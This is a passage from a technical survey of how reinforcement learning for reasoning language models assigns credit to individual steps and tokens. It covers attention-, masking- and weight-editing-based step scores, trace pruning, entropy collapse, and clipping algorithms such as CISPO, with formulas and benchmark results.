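Here r is the reward for the whole response and V(question) is the model's chance of success at the start. GRPO estimates the same total by subtracting the group's average reward from r. On a question that the model solves a quarter of the time, a correct response has a total of 0.75. GRPO credits every token equally, whereas step advantages divide the total among the steps. A step that raises the chance of success from 0.25 to 0.90 gets 0.65 of the 0.75, and a re-check that leaves that chance unchanged gets zero.

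Interpretability needs more precise estimates than reinforcement learning does, because an explanation of one trace has to be right about individual steps. Training can tolerate noisy estimates as long as the errors average out over many steps and responses, which is why nine rollouts can be enough. By the formula above, nine rollouts could reliably detect only a change of about 0.66 in a single step. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, adds that an estimate from rollouts is not necessarily the causal effect of a step, partly because restarting a model from text may not exactly reproduce its original internal state.

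The overlap weakens the case that reinforcement learning got step-level credit assignment from interpretability, since *VinePPO* assigned credit to steps using only outputs and rewards. Only receiver heads, attention suppression and the resilience test for ideas that return have no counterpart in *VinePPO*, and the first two use the model's internals.

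## Using step importance to prune traces and assign credit

Researchers can use a score for each reasoning step to prune traces or assign credit during training. Pruning removes low-scoring steps from a trace and trains the model on the rest. Credit assignment keeps the whole trace but varies how strongly the reward acts on each step. Because resampling takes so much compute, many researchers use scores that need less, which they get from attention, masking text or editing the model's weights.

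Pruning methods typically remove 40–60% of the tokens on standard maths problems. Much of that saving comes from cutting text after the answer or penalising length, neither of which requires looking inside the model. There is better evidence that internal signals help with credit assignment, where the gains are a few points of accuracy.

### Pruning by attention

Lan, Dai and Li (2026), in *CRISP*, take their score from a single token, the tag that closes the reasoning. In the deeper layers of a 7-billion-parameter distilled R1, they saw that the model attends mainly to this tag while it writes the final answer, and much less to the reasoning itself. They inferred that the tag's activation summarises what the answer needs, so the steps that the tag attends to should be the important ones. The score of a step r is the attention from the tag to each token t in the step, summed over layers l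 and heads h and averaged over the step:

S(r) = (1/|r|) Σ_t Σ_l Σ_h A_{l,h}(tag, t)

To test the score, they removed steps from traces and measured how improbable the final answer became. Removing high-scoring steps made it much less probable, removing low-scoring steps had a small effect, and removing random steps had an effect in between.

CRISP then works through a trace step by step and builds a shorter version, C. It merges a step with the previous one if the two are very similar. Otherwise, it may delete or rewrite a step in the lowest-scoring 20%, keep or rewrite one in the top 30%, and only rewrite one in the middle. Among the permitted operations, it picks the one with the highest reward:

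R(a) = log P(y | x, C + a) − log P(y | x, C) − 0.005 · length(a)

Here x is the question, y is the correct answer and a is the text that the operation would add. Deleting a step has a reward of zero, so a rewritten step of 100 tokens earns a higher reward only if it makes the correct answer at least 1.65 times as likely, since e^0.5 is about 1.65. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, then turns the shortened traces into fluent text, and Lan and colleagues fine-tune the original model on them.

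Across three sets of maths problems, the 7-billion-parameter model used 58% fewer tokens, and its average accuracy rose from 83.6% to 83.9%. Accuracy fell by 3.2 points on MATH-500 but rose by 5 points on AMC23, a competition set so small that 5 points is two questions. Responses on AMC23 were also limited to 8,192 tokens, so some of the gain may come from more responses finishing within the limit.

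CRISP's results depended heavily on a final rewriting stage by DeepSeek-V3. Without it, the fine-tuned model scored 70.6% on MATH-500 instead of 84.2% and used more tokens. Even before that stage, CRISP left only 3.2% of steps unchanged and used a language model to rewrite 57.2%. The ablation removes the final rewriting but keeps the attention scores, so it does not show how much the scores contribute.

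*ThoughtFold* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) prunes correct responses during reinforcement learning. It first searches for the shortest opening part of the trace from which the model can still give the right answer. It then scores the remaining steps by how much attention they receive from the answer, and searches for the smallest share of top-scoring steps that still leads to the right answer.

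Each attempt yields a pair of traces for preference training, which makes the shorter trace more likely relative to the longer one if the shorter one still works, and less likely if it fails. Liu and colleagues apply this training only to selected parts of each pair, such as the deleted steps and the step that follows each cut, and combine it with ordinary GRPO.

On four models, ThoughtFold reduced tokens by 39% to 56% and raised average accuracy by 1.0 to 2.8 points. Reinforcement learning with a simple length penalty saved 33% to 51%, but accuracy fell by 0.3 to 3.3 points. The ablation on Qwen3-8B separates the sources of the saving:

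| Version | Average accuracy (%) | Average tokens | Saving compared with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 77.08 | 9,932 | – |
| Cut the end of the trace only | 78.68 | 6,628 | 33.3% |
| Also remove inner steps at random | 77.90 | 6,511 | 34.4% |
| Also remove inner steps by attention | 79.00 | 5,874 | 40.9% |

Choosing inner steps by attention clearly works better than choosing them at random, but it accounts for only about 16% of the tokens saved. Most of the saving comes from cutting the end of the trace, which requires only the model's answers.

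### Pruning by text similarity

*ChainPrune* (Pan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) looks for redundancy in the wording. It samples 16 traces per problem and turns each step into an embedding, a vector that represents the step's meaning. It then merges steps with similar embeddings into a single node in a tree, so that a good continuation from one trace can follow an equivalent step in another. Steps with similar wording can differ in logic, so it accepts a merge only if the merge does not make the model more uncertain about the text as a whole.

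They want traces with fewer steps as well as fewer tokens. Among correct responses to the same question, the one with the fewest tokens also had the fewest steps only 34% of the time. In their example, one solution to a simple addition problem uses 242 tokens in 13 short steps, and another uses 348 tokens in 6 longer ones. Preference training then favours short, correct paths through the tree over much longer or incorrect ones.

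ChainPrune reduced tokens by an average of 28.1% without lowering accuracy. On MATH-500, the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter distilled R1 rose from 92.4% to 93.0%, and its correct responses shrank from 3,709 tokens to 2,170. A simpler method, which favors the shortest correct sample and uses the same training objective, reached 92.8% with 2,373 tokens. It achieved 87% of ChainPrune's token saving without building a tree.

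ChainPrune uses attention only to motivate its method. A plot shows that the model attends mostly to recent tokens after equivalent steps, which Pan and colleagues take as a sign that such steps are interchangeable. The pruning uses embeddings and token probabilities, so its performance probably doesn't depend on the attention analysis.

### Attention as a credit signal

*Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct link between this kind of analysis and reinforcement learning. The researchers, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Alibaba, cite both *Thought Anchors* and Venhoff and colleagues' steering vectors. They write that such accounts "rarely yield process-aware training recipes", and propose a recipe of their own.

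They began by measuring how far back each attention head of Qwen3-4B-Base looks, on average, when the model answers maths questions. They called the 30% of heads with the shortest distances local and the 30% with the longest distances global, and averaged the attention weights within each group. Two metrics follow from these averages:

WAAD(t) = Σ_s A_local(t, s) · min(t − s, 10)

FAI(s) = the average of A_global(t, s) over tokens t that come 10 to 100 positions after s

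WAAD, the windowed average attention distance, measures how far back the local heads attend from a given token, with distances capped at 10. If the heads put 90% of their attention weight on the previous token and 10% on a token 50 places back, WAAD is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10, or 1.9. If they split the weight equally between the two, it is 5.5. WAAD is low inside a stock phrase such as "by the way" and spikes where a new phrase begins. FAI, or future attention influence, measures how much attention a token receives from later tokens.

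Li and colleagues describe a two-step pattern. The model first attends to earlier text to plan a phrase, producing a "preplan" token with high WAAD. At the same position or soon after, it writes an "anchor" token with high FAI, which later text repeatedly attends to. In 70 sampled problems, 52.5% of FAI peaks coincided with or followed a WAAD peak, compared with 36.9% expected by chance, so the pattern is a real tendency, though many anchors do not fit it.

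They also replaced individual tokens with other likely ones and let the model continue. In 87% of trials, changing a token at a high-FAI position altered the later text more than changing one at a low-FAI position. The test compared the words used, so it shows influence on the text but not necessarily on whether the answer is correct.

Li and colleagues' work partly confirms *Thought Anchors*. They computed FAI from both receiver heads and their own global heads, and the peaks coincided 60.8% of the time, compared with 22.4% by chance. The two ways of choosing heads therefore identify many of the same tokens. The training method itself uses the global heads, not the receiver heads.

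During training, the method multiplies the advantage by 1.5 for selected tokens and leaves it unchanged for the rest. In the earlier example of a question that the model solves in two of eight attempts, selected tokens would get +2.60 instead of +1.73 in a correct response, and −0.87 instead of −0.58 in a wrong one. One version selects preplan tokens and another selects anchors. A coupled version starts from the anchors, but when nearby text largely determines an anchor, it moves part of that anchor's bonus to the preplan token before it.

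The table compares the coupled version with plain GRPO, the same bonus on random tokens, and a bonus on tokens where the model is uncertain. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Test | GRPO | Random tokens | High-entropy tokens | Coupled attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown puzzle, 4B model | 52.6 | 55.0 | 57.7 | 63.1 |
| Five maths tests, 4B model, 1,024-token limit | 37.1 | 37.1 | 37.2 | 39.2 |
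| Five maths tests, 8B model, 1,024-token limit | 39.4 | 39.6 | 40.1 | 43.2 |
| Five maths tests, 4B model, 8,192-token limit | 44.8 | 44.7 | 44.5 | 47.3 |

Other controls also suggest that the choice of tokens matters. Amplifying every token in the 8-billion-parameter model gave 39.8% accuracy, barely above GRPO, so larger updates do not explain the gain. Amplifying the 40% of tokens that ranked lowest reduced accuracy to 32.5%.

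The size of the gain is less certain. Amplifying the top 40% of tokens gave 43.2%, but the top 20% gave 40.6% and the top 60% gave 40.2%. The account of planning and anchoring doesn't explain why the benefit should be so much larger at 40%, so part of the best result may reflect tuning or chance. Li and colleagues also limited responses to 1,024 tokens in most of the experiments because they expected longer contexts to dilute the effect, but reasoning models often write ten times as much.

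The method requires some extra computation. Fast training and inference software does not store full attention weights, so Li and colleagues run each finished response once through another copy of the model that stores them.

Attention outperformed both random selection and token entropy. Few other results show as clearly that a model's internals provide useful information. However, Li and colleagues did not compare attention with credit from rollouts, and they caution that attention maps are not complete causal explanations of reasoning.

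### Masking a step

A model may attend to a step without needing it. Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Credit*, therefore hide parts of the reasoning and measure how much less likely the model's answer becomes. If r is the reasoning, a is the answer and s is a span of text, the importance of s is

I(s) = log P(a | x, r) − log P(a | x, r with s masked)

A program finds up to ten spans per response by looking for equations, calculations and sentence boundaries, and replaces each in turn with the same number of padding tokens. The method then rescales the spans' importance scores within the response and gives tokens weights ranging from 0.5 in the least important span to 4 in the most important. These weights multiply the advantage in DAPO, a variant of GRPO.

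In one example, the problem is to find how many of 36 dishes a man who avoids mango can eat. Three dishes contain mango salsa, one-sixth of the 36 contain fresh mango and one contains mango jelly, but he can pick the mango out of two of them. The calculation 1/6 × 36 = 6 has the highest score. The final subtraction, 36 − 10 + 2 = 28, has the lowest, which Khandoga and colleagues attribute to its being mechanical. It may also score low because the next line repeats 28, so the model can copy the answer from there. In that case, the method would give the minimum weight to a step that the solution needs. Deleting a sentence can understate its importance for much the same reason.

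On GSM8K, masking-based weights raised the accuracy of three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters by 0.8 to 1.1 points over DAPO. Inverting the weights, so that important spans counted least, lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 1.8 points. Random weights changed it by between −0.9 and +0.2 points. This ordering would be expected if the scores reflect real differences in importance. However, each result averages only three training runs, and only one of the three gains was statistically significant at the end of training.

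The extra computation lengthened training by 32% to 74%. However, the models matched DAPO's final accuracy after 100 to 225 of the 500 steps, which could offset the extra time. The method did not consistently improve results on programming problems. Khandoga and colleagues suggest that correct code depends on many parts at once, and their program detects arithmetic rather than loops or conditions.

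The paper traces masking to interpretability research on image classifiers, in which researchers covered parts of a picture to find out which ones mattered. It also cites a reinforcement learning result as a direct motivation: the finding in *VinePPO* that most reasoning tokens do not affect the chance of success. The general technique came from interpretability research, but it is much older than reasoning models and uses only the model's output probabilities.

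### Editing the weights

Masking a step fails to remove its influence if later text repeats what it said. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* tries to avoid this by changing the model's weights and leaving the text alone. For each step, the researchers train a separate copy of the model so that it becomes unlikely to write that step after the preceding text h. A second term in the objective keeps the copy's other predictions close to the original's. They then take the answer a that the original model would give if it had to stop just before the step, and compare the two models' confidence in it:

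credit = | ℓ_original(a | h) − ℓ_edited(a | h) |

Here ℓ is the answer's average log-probability per token. A large difference suggests that the computation behind the step also supports the answer. This inference assumes that making a step's wording unlikely also suppresses the computation that produced it, which the researchers acknowledge is an approximation. The formula takes the absolute value, so an edit that makes the model more confident also counts as evidence of importance.

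Two checks support the score. Suppressing high-credit steps changed the model's answers much more often than suppressing low-credit steps did. Accuracy on unrelated questions was similar in both cases, so general damage to the model does not explain the difference.

The researchers also compared interventional credit with attention and with step entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty while it writes a step. They took 50 correct traces from the 7-billion-parameter distilled R1, deleted a growing share of the steps, starting with the lowest-scoring under each measure, and had the model answer from what remained. Interventional credit generally preserved accuracy best, especially when they deleted a large share. The sample is small, but the test suggests that attention is a convenient substitute for causal importance but not the best available measure of it.

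Editing the weights for every step would take too much computation during reinforcement learning, so the researchers labelled the steps of 1,000 traces in advance. They marked the top 40% as important and trained a 4-billion-parameter classifier to predict the labels from the text. The classifier's target differs from the step advantage that Du and colleagues studied. Their trained models did poorly on correct responses.

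Long correct responses get slightly less reward than short ones, so they can end up with a negative advantage. In correct responses, the method reduces positive advantages on unimportant steps and removes negative advantages from important ones. For the 7-billion-parameter model, if a correct response had an advantage of +0.6, its important steps would keep +0.6 and the rest would get +0.3. If the advantage were −0.1, the important steps would get 0 and the rest would keep −0.1.

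Across six maths benchmarks, this model used 62% fewer tokens, and its average accuracy rose from 69.4% to 73.9%. An earlier method with a similar length-penalised reward but no step credit reached 73.7% accuracy with 4,233 tokens, while this model used 2,491. Step credit therefore seems to have shortened responses by a further 41% with little effect on accuracy. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the further reduction was 18%.

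The advantage over attention was smaller in training than in the deletion test. A method that assigns step credit by attention reached 73.1% with 2,922 tokens on the larger model. On the smaller model, it produced slightly shorter responses than interventional credit but scored 1.1 points lower.

Several of these papers tested the 7-billion-parameter distilled R1 on MATH-500. The last three rows come from the paper on interventional credit and share one baseline.

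| Method | Basis for the step score | Accuracy (%) | Tokens | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lan and colleagues: CRISP | Attention from the closing tag | 87.4 → 84.2 | 3,053 → 1,146 | 62% |
| Liu and colleagues: ThoughtFold | Attention from the answer | 85.8 → 94.4 | 5,590 → 2,089 | 63% |
| Pan and colleagues: ChainPrune | Text similarity | 92.4 → 93.0 | 4,621 → 2,643 | 43% |
| Interventional step credit | Edited weights | 90.8 → 91.9 | 3,713 → 948 | 74% |
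| Competing step credit | Attention | 90.8 → 92.8 | 3,713 → 1,300 | 65% |
| Length-penalised reward | None | 90.8 → 93.8 | 3,713 → 1,700 | 54% |

The unmodified model's accuracy varies by almost seven points between papers, and its average response length by more than 2,500 tokens, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. ThoughtFold's large gain in accuracy comes mostly from ordinary reinforcement learning, since GRPO alone reached 93.6% in the same experiments. Where the baseline is the same, the length-penalised reward without step scores cut token use by more than half and had the highest accuracy, and adding step scores mainly shortened the responses further.

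### Text after the answer

A method can also target text written after the answer without scoring steps. Wei and colleagues' rollout editing cuts a successful trace soon after the correct answer appears. The answer's first appearance isn't always a safe place to cut, because it may fall in the middle of a calculation. They therefore prompt the model for a final answer after each sentence from that point on, and cut at the first sentence after which it closes its reasoning with the same answer.

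The edited response joins the GRPO group with a score of 1. Other correct responses score 0, and wrong ones score −1. Suppose the model answers a question correctly every time and Wei and colleagues' method can shorten every response. With plain GRPO, the model would learn nothing from these responses. With the edited responses added, half the scores are 1 and half are 0, so the edited responses get an advantage of +1 and the originals get −1.

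That negative advantage would also discourage the reasoning that led to the answer, which the original trace shares with its edited copy. The method therefore leaves this shared part of the original out of the update and penalizes only what came after the cut. ThoughtFold needs a similar precaution. When Liu and colleagues applied the preference to whole traces, average accuracy on Qwen3-8B fell to 75.8%, below the 77.1% of plain GRPO.

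*Know When to Stop* focuses on traces in which the model reaches the right answer and then abandons it. A program finds each point where the model commits to an answer, for example by writing "the answer is", and divides the trace there. A segment that ends in a correct answer gets positive credit, and one that ends in a wrong answer gets negative credit. Repeated confirmations of a correct answer get less and less credit. The negative credit grows with each token in the segment, up to three times its initial size.

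A trace might propose a wrong answer, find the right one, and then change to another wrong one. If its advantage is −0.58, segment-level credit gives the part that found the right answer +0.58 and the part that abandoned it a penalty that grows from −0.58 to −1.74. The method also changes the reward so that a trace that found the right answer and lost it scores higher than one that never found it.

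Adding segment-level credit to GRPO raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on four maths benchmarks from 56.95% to 57.48%. With a variant called Dr. GRPO, the average rose from 58.13% to 59.45%, although the score on the 2025 AIME fell by 2.8 points. The largest gain was about 4 points, on a 14-billion-parameter model. Without the partial reward for finding the right answer, the average with GRPO fell to 54.6%, which means much of the benefit depends on that reward.

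Unlike rollout editing, the method doesn't necessarily shorten responses. The researchers describe the trained model as "reasoning longer but more productively". Its correct traces resolved contradictions about twice as often as those of the GRPO model. Both methods need an answer parser and a reference answer, but neither uses the model's internals.

### Credit from new continuations

*VinePPO*, which predates *Thought Anchors*, assigns credit by restarting the model from points in a trace. Its main drawback is that it generates many additional responses, most of them from steps that make little difference.

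In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) reduce this waste by choosing where to restart. In their theoretical analysis, p is the probability that a randomly chosen point in a trace is one where a clearly better next step was available. Ignoring constant factors, an algorithm that could identify such points perfectly would need only p² times as many samples, and its guaranteed improvement per update would be 1/p times as large. If p is 0.1, it would need one hundredth of the samples and its guaranteed improvement would be 10 times as large. The sample count excludes the work of finding those points.

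The researchers, most of them at Meta, have the model review its own failed response and identify the first wrong step. They restart just before that step, sample several new continuations, and train the model only on the new text. Differences in reward between the continuations then reflect choices made after the restart.

This method outperformed both plain GRPO and restarts from random steps across a range of reasoning tests. On programming problems, it learned two to three times as fast as either. The comparison with random restarts shows that knowing which step went wrong helps training, even when that knowledge comes from the model's own judgement rather than its activations.

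That judgement is often wrong. When the text before the restart was free of errors, the model corrected its answer nearly twice as often as when an error remained. Locating errors more accurately could therefore improve this otherwise black-box method, and interpretability might help with that. However, the hidden-state probes that Subhnil and colleagues tested for this purpose were only slightly more accurate than a classifier using simple features of the text.

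## High-entropy tokens and entropy control in reinforcement learning

Token entropy, the model's uncertainty over the next token, can be used to find the steps that matter with almost no extra computation, unlike rollouts, masking and weight editing. Researchers use it to choose which tokens to train on and to notice when a model has stopped trying new approaches. Related work on clipping, a standard safeguard in reinforcement learning, led to CISPO, an algorithm that the Chinese company MiniMax has used in two generations of models. CISPO is one of the field's better-documented cases of adoption, though it does not use activations or attention.

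### Forking tokens

The entropy at position t is

H_t = −Σ_v p_t(v) · ln p_t(v)

where p_t(v) is the probability of token v and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose only two tokens are possible. A 50/50 split has an entropy of about 0.69, a 60/40 split 0.67, a 90/10 split 0.33 and a 99.9/0.1 split 0.008. Entropy is a property of the position, not the word, so "wait" may be uncertain in one place and almost inevitable in another.

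In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) from Alibaba's Qwen team and Tsinghua University measured the entropy of more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving AIME problems. About half of the tokens (50.64%) had an entropy below 0.01, which means the model was nearly certain of them. The top 20% exceeded 0.672, roughly the entropy of a 60/40 choice between two tokens. Low-entropy tokens were often word endings or parts of formulas. Frequent words with high average entropy included "wait", "however", "thus" and "suppose", which connect steps or introduce assumptions. The researchers call high-entropy tokens forking tokens because the reasoning can take different paths there.

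To test this interpretation, they used one sampling temperature for forking tokens, where entropy exceeded 0.672, and another for all other tokens. Sampling divides the model's token scores by the temperature before converting them to probabilities, so a high temperature makes the probabilities more even and a low one favours the top choice. Lowering the temperature at forking tokens hurt accuracy much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it at forking tokens worked much better than raising it at other tokens, where a higher temperature could turn the output into nonsense.

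Part of this result is arithmetic. Where one token has a 99.9% probability and another has 0.1%, lowering the temperature changes almost nothing, but raising it from 1 to 2 lifts the unlikely token to about 3%, which would cause many mistakes over thousands of tokens. The more informative finding is that moderately raising the temperature at forking tokens improved accuracy, which suggests that the model benefits from variety at those points.

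Reinforcement learning seems to keep most high-entropy positions the same. Wang and colleagues trained the Qwen3-14B base model with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, then measured token entropy in the trained model's responses under both models. The 20% of positions with the highest entropy under each model overlapped by 86.67%, compared with 20% by chance. Entropy also changed most where it was already high. These results fit Ward and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning reuses a backtracking direction already present in the base model.

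### Training on a fifth of the tokens

Wang and colleagues then changed DAPO so that only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch contributed to the update. The table compares this version with ordinary DAPO, using 16 responses per question.

| Base model | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | Average of six maths tests (%) | Average tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33.3 → 34.6 | 25.4 → 26.3 | 53.7 → 54.2 | 4,022 → 5,508 |
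| Qwen3-14B | 45.2 → 50.4 | 38.1 → 42.9 | 61.4 → 64.4 | 4,752 → 7,628 |
| Qwen3-32B | 55.8 → 63.5 | 45.6 → 56.7 | 66.6 → 70.7 | 5,849 → 7,227 |

The smallest model did about as well as with full training, while the largest scored 7.71 points higher on the 2024 AIME and 11.04 points higher on the 2025 AIME. Wang and colleagues suggest that small models lack the capacity to benefit from more exploration. When they trained the 8B model only on the other 80% of tokens, its accuracy dropped substantially. Keeping 10% or 50% of tokens instead of 20% made little difference at 8B, and keeping 10% was only slightly worse in the larger models.

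The 32B model also improved on programming problems, although its training data was mostly mathematical. There is less evidence from outside the Qwen family. Llama-3.1-8B initially solved only about 1% of the training problems, so the researchers had to fine-tune it on solutions from a Qwen model before reinforcement learning could work. Training only on forking tokens still did better than training on all tokens, but accuracy was low either way, and Wang and colleagues consider this result less convincing.

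These are gains in capability rather than efficiency, since responses became 24% to 61% longer. They also don't prove that low-entropy tokens are irrelevant. The model uses the same weights for every token, so an update at a forking token also changes its predictions at other tokens.

### Why entropy collapses

Reinforcement learning tends to remove the uncertainty that makes exploration possible. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 base models from four families on maths and programming. Average entropy fell sharply at the start of training and then kept falling towards zero, a pattern researchers call entropy collapse. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates.

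Accuracy R and average entropy H followed a simple curve:

R = −a · e^H + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and the training data, but they stayed the same across the three reinforcement learning algorithms that Cui and colleagues compared. Accuracy reaches its ceiling of b − a when entropy falls to zero. Using only the first 36 training steps, the researchers predicted the final accuracy of Qwen2.5 models with an average error of 0.5 points on maths and 1.9 on programming. The curve describes training without measures to preserve entropy, and the researchers caution that it may not be universal.

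They explain the collapse by following one update through to its effect on entropy. The model gives each possible token v a score z_v, and the token's probability p_v is proportional to e^(z_v). If an update changes the scores by small amounts Δz_v, a token becomes more likely when its score rises by more than the average:

Δp_v ≈ p_v · (Δz_v − mean Δz)

The mean here weights each token by its probability. Since the changes in probability add up to zero, the change in entropy simplifies to

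ΔH ≈ −Σ_v Δp_v · ln p_v ≈ −Cov(ln p_v, Δz_v)

Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together, so entropy falls when an update mostly raises the scores of tokens that were already likely.

The remaining step connects the scores to the advantage. In the basic policy-gradient method, the expected change in a token's score is its probability times its advantage, multiplied by the learning rate η. In a variant called natural policy gradient, the probability drops out, which leaves

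ΔH ≈ −η · Cov(ln p_v, A_v)

If a model gives 90% probability to a token that leads to a correct answer and 10% to one that leads to a wrong answer, the expected reward is 0.9 and the advantages are +0.1 and −0.9. The covariance is about +0.20, so entropy falls by about 0.20η. If the unlikely token is the correct one instead, the advantages are −0.1 and +0.9, and entropy rises by the same amount. A model that is usually right when it is confident will therefore lose entropy as it learns.

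The derivation assumes that training can adjust each score separately, but in a real network the scores depend on shared weights. Cui and colleagues checked the result on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model by treating each whole response as a single choice. The covariance stayed positive throughout training, and its curve closely resembled that of the rate at which entropy fell. The covariance was higher on easy questions, where the model's confidence is more often justified.

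### Restraining a few tokens

A standard remedy in reinforcement learning is to reward entropy directly with a bonus. Cui and colleagues found the bonus hard to tune. Small bonuses had little effect, a large one made entropy explode, and one that kept entropy stable did not improve accuracy over the other settings.

They instead looked for the tokens responsible for the collapse, giving each token i in a batch a score based on the covariance:

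c_i = (ln p_i − mean ln p) · (A_i − mean A)

At the first training step, the average score was 0.003, but the top 0.02% of tokens averaged 5.65. The first method, Clip-Cov, removes a random selection of high-scoring tokens from the update, equal to one in 5,000 of all tokens. The second, KL-Cov, keeps the highest-scoring tokens in the update but penalises changes to their probabilities.

On seven maths tests, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 38.6% with GRPO, 40.4% with Clip-Cov and 40.6% with KL-Cov. The differences were larger at 32 billion parameters, where the averages were 45.8%, 50.3% and 52.2%. Clip-Cov and KL-Cov also led to longer responses, as did training on forking tokens.

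*Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) combines the two ideas by penalising changes at low-entropy tokens, most heavily where the covariance is high. This leaves the model freer to change at forking tokens.

### How clipping discarded "Wait"

Generating responses is slow, so training usually reuses each batch for several updates. After the first update, the model is no longer quite the one that wrote the responses. PPO and GRPO track the difference with a ratio for each token:

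ρ = p_new(token) / p_old(token)

In a response with a positive advantage, a token stops contributing to the gradient once the ratio of its new probability to its old one exceeds 1 + ε, where ε is often 0.2. This clipping prevents large updates, but it affects rare tokens most. With ε at 0.2, a token that rises from 1% to 1.3% has a ratio of 1.3 and stops contributing, while a token that rises from 80% to 90% has a ratio of 1.125 and still contributes.

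*MiniMax-M1* (MiniMax, 2025), the report on a reasoning model of the same name, says that GRPO failed to produce long reasoning in early experiments because of clipping. Words such as "However", "Recheck", "Wait" and "Aha" were rare in the base model's output. MiniMax made 16 rounds of updates on each batch, and the first update tended to push these words' ratios past the clipping limit, so they contributed nothing to later updates on that batch.

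DAPO's answer to this problem, known as clip-higher, is to raise the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28. MiniMax found that less effective with so many updates. Its own algorithm, CISPO, limits how much weight a token can have but never drops the token. Each token contributes

sg(min(ρ, 1 + ε)) · A · ln p_new(token)

to the objective, where sg means that training treats the weight as a fixed number. Suppose the ratio is 3 and the advantage is positive. GRPO would ignore the token. CISPO with a cap of 2 would include it with a weight of 2.

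The steering and resampling experiments showed that "Wait" does not reliably indicate useful reasoning, so it helps that CISPO treats the word like any other token. CISPO keeps it in the updates and lets the reward determine whether the model should write it more often.

In MiniMax's test on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, CISPO matched DAPO's accuracy on the 2024 AIME in half the training steps. The company then used CISPO to train the 456-billion-parameter M1. The full reinforcement learning run took three weeks on 512 GPUs and cost an estimated $534,700 in rental, though M1's attention design also helped lower the cost. MiniMax (2026) reports in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* that it adapted CISPO for its next generation of models, which work as agents over long sequences of actions. It kept the cap on the ratio but made the advantage depend on the rewards that come after each action.

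It is less clear how much of this MiniMax owes to research on forking tokens. The M1 report uses the word "forks" and cites both Wang and colleagues and Cui and colleagues on why low-probability tokens matter, but MiniMax says it identified the fault through ablations, which are experiments that change one part of the training at a time. The cited research may have helped explain the fault, but MiniMax does not credit it with the remedy. Any engineer with access to the training run could also have found the problem by recording which tokens the clipping removed.

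*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the upper clipping limit lowers entropy and the lower limit raises it even if the rewards are random and the model has nothing to learn from them. Some of the entropy collapse may therefore come from clipping rather than from learning.

### CISPO in larger comparisons

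Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, provide the most demanding outside test of CISPO. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours comparing training choices, mostly on an 8-billion-parameter model solving maths problems. They described each run with a curve that relates the pass rate R to the compute C:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

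R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling (not the advantage). C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B controls how quickly it approaches the ceiling.

In Khatri and colleagues' first comparison, CISPO and GSPO both reached a much higher ceiling than DAPO. GSPO computes one ratio for the whole response. CISPO was marginally better than GSPO late in training, so they included CISPO in their final recipe, ScaleRL.

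They then reversed one choice at a time in the finished recipe. Replacing CISPO with DAPO left the ceiling about the same but lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77. If both runs reached half their eventual gain at the same amount of compute, then at twice that amount CISPO would have made 80% of its gain and DAPO 77%. CISPO was also much less sensitive to the choice of clipping limit. Other parts of ScaleRL evidently made up for most of DAPO's disadvantage. In a good modern recipe, CISPO seems to save compute and tuning effort without making the final model much better.

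The algorithms are also available in open-source training libraries. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) shows how to select CISPO with a single setting in TRL, and *Recipe: Entropy Mechanism*, in verl's documentation, covers Clip-Cov and KL-Cov. The algorithms are therefore easy to try, but their availability is not evidence of how many developers use them for models in production.

### Uncertainty is a rough guide to planning

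A model may be uncertain because it is choosing a strategy or just because it could phrase a sentence in several ways. In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these two cases by identifying planning tokens directly. They collected phrases of three to five words from successful solutions, grouped them by meaning and kept the groups that appeared in the most solutions. A token counts as a planning token if it belongs to one of these phrases, such as "let's try a different approach".

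More than half of the planning tokens were in the top 30% by entropy. They were at least 1.7 times as common there as chance would predict, so entropy carries some information about planning. But under 10% of high-entropy tokens were planning tokens, so anyone who uses entropy to find strategic choices will mostly select other tokens.

The definition of a planning token is also rough. It counts every word in a planning phrase, even though the words that follow "let's try a" may be nearly certain. It would miss a rare but decisive idea for one problem, because the method looks for phrases that recur across many solutions. The low overlap between planning tokens and high-entropy tokens is therefore a stronger reason not to call high-entropy tokens strategic than not to train on them.

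The researchers' own training method, HICRA, raises the advantage of each planning token by 20% of its absolute value. HICRA calculates the advantage as the reward minus the average reward, without dividing by the standard deviation. In the earlier example of a question that the model solves in two of eight attempts, this gives +0.75 for correct responses and −0.25 for wrong ones. Planning tokens get +0.90 and −0.20 instead, so the method reinforces planning more strongly after a success and penalises it less after a failure.

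A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with HICRA scored 73.1% on the 2024 AIME and 65.1% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 68.5% and 60.0% with GRPO. On Llama-3.1-8B, HICRA improved four of six results slightly and worsened two. In one test, a uniform entropy bonus lowered a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's score on MATH-500 from 77.6% to 57.4%. Responses also became much longer, which suggests the bonus encouraged variety where the model needed to be precise.

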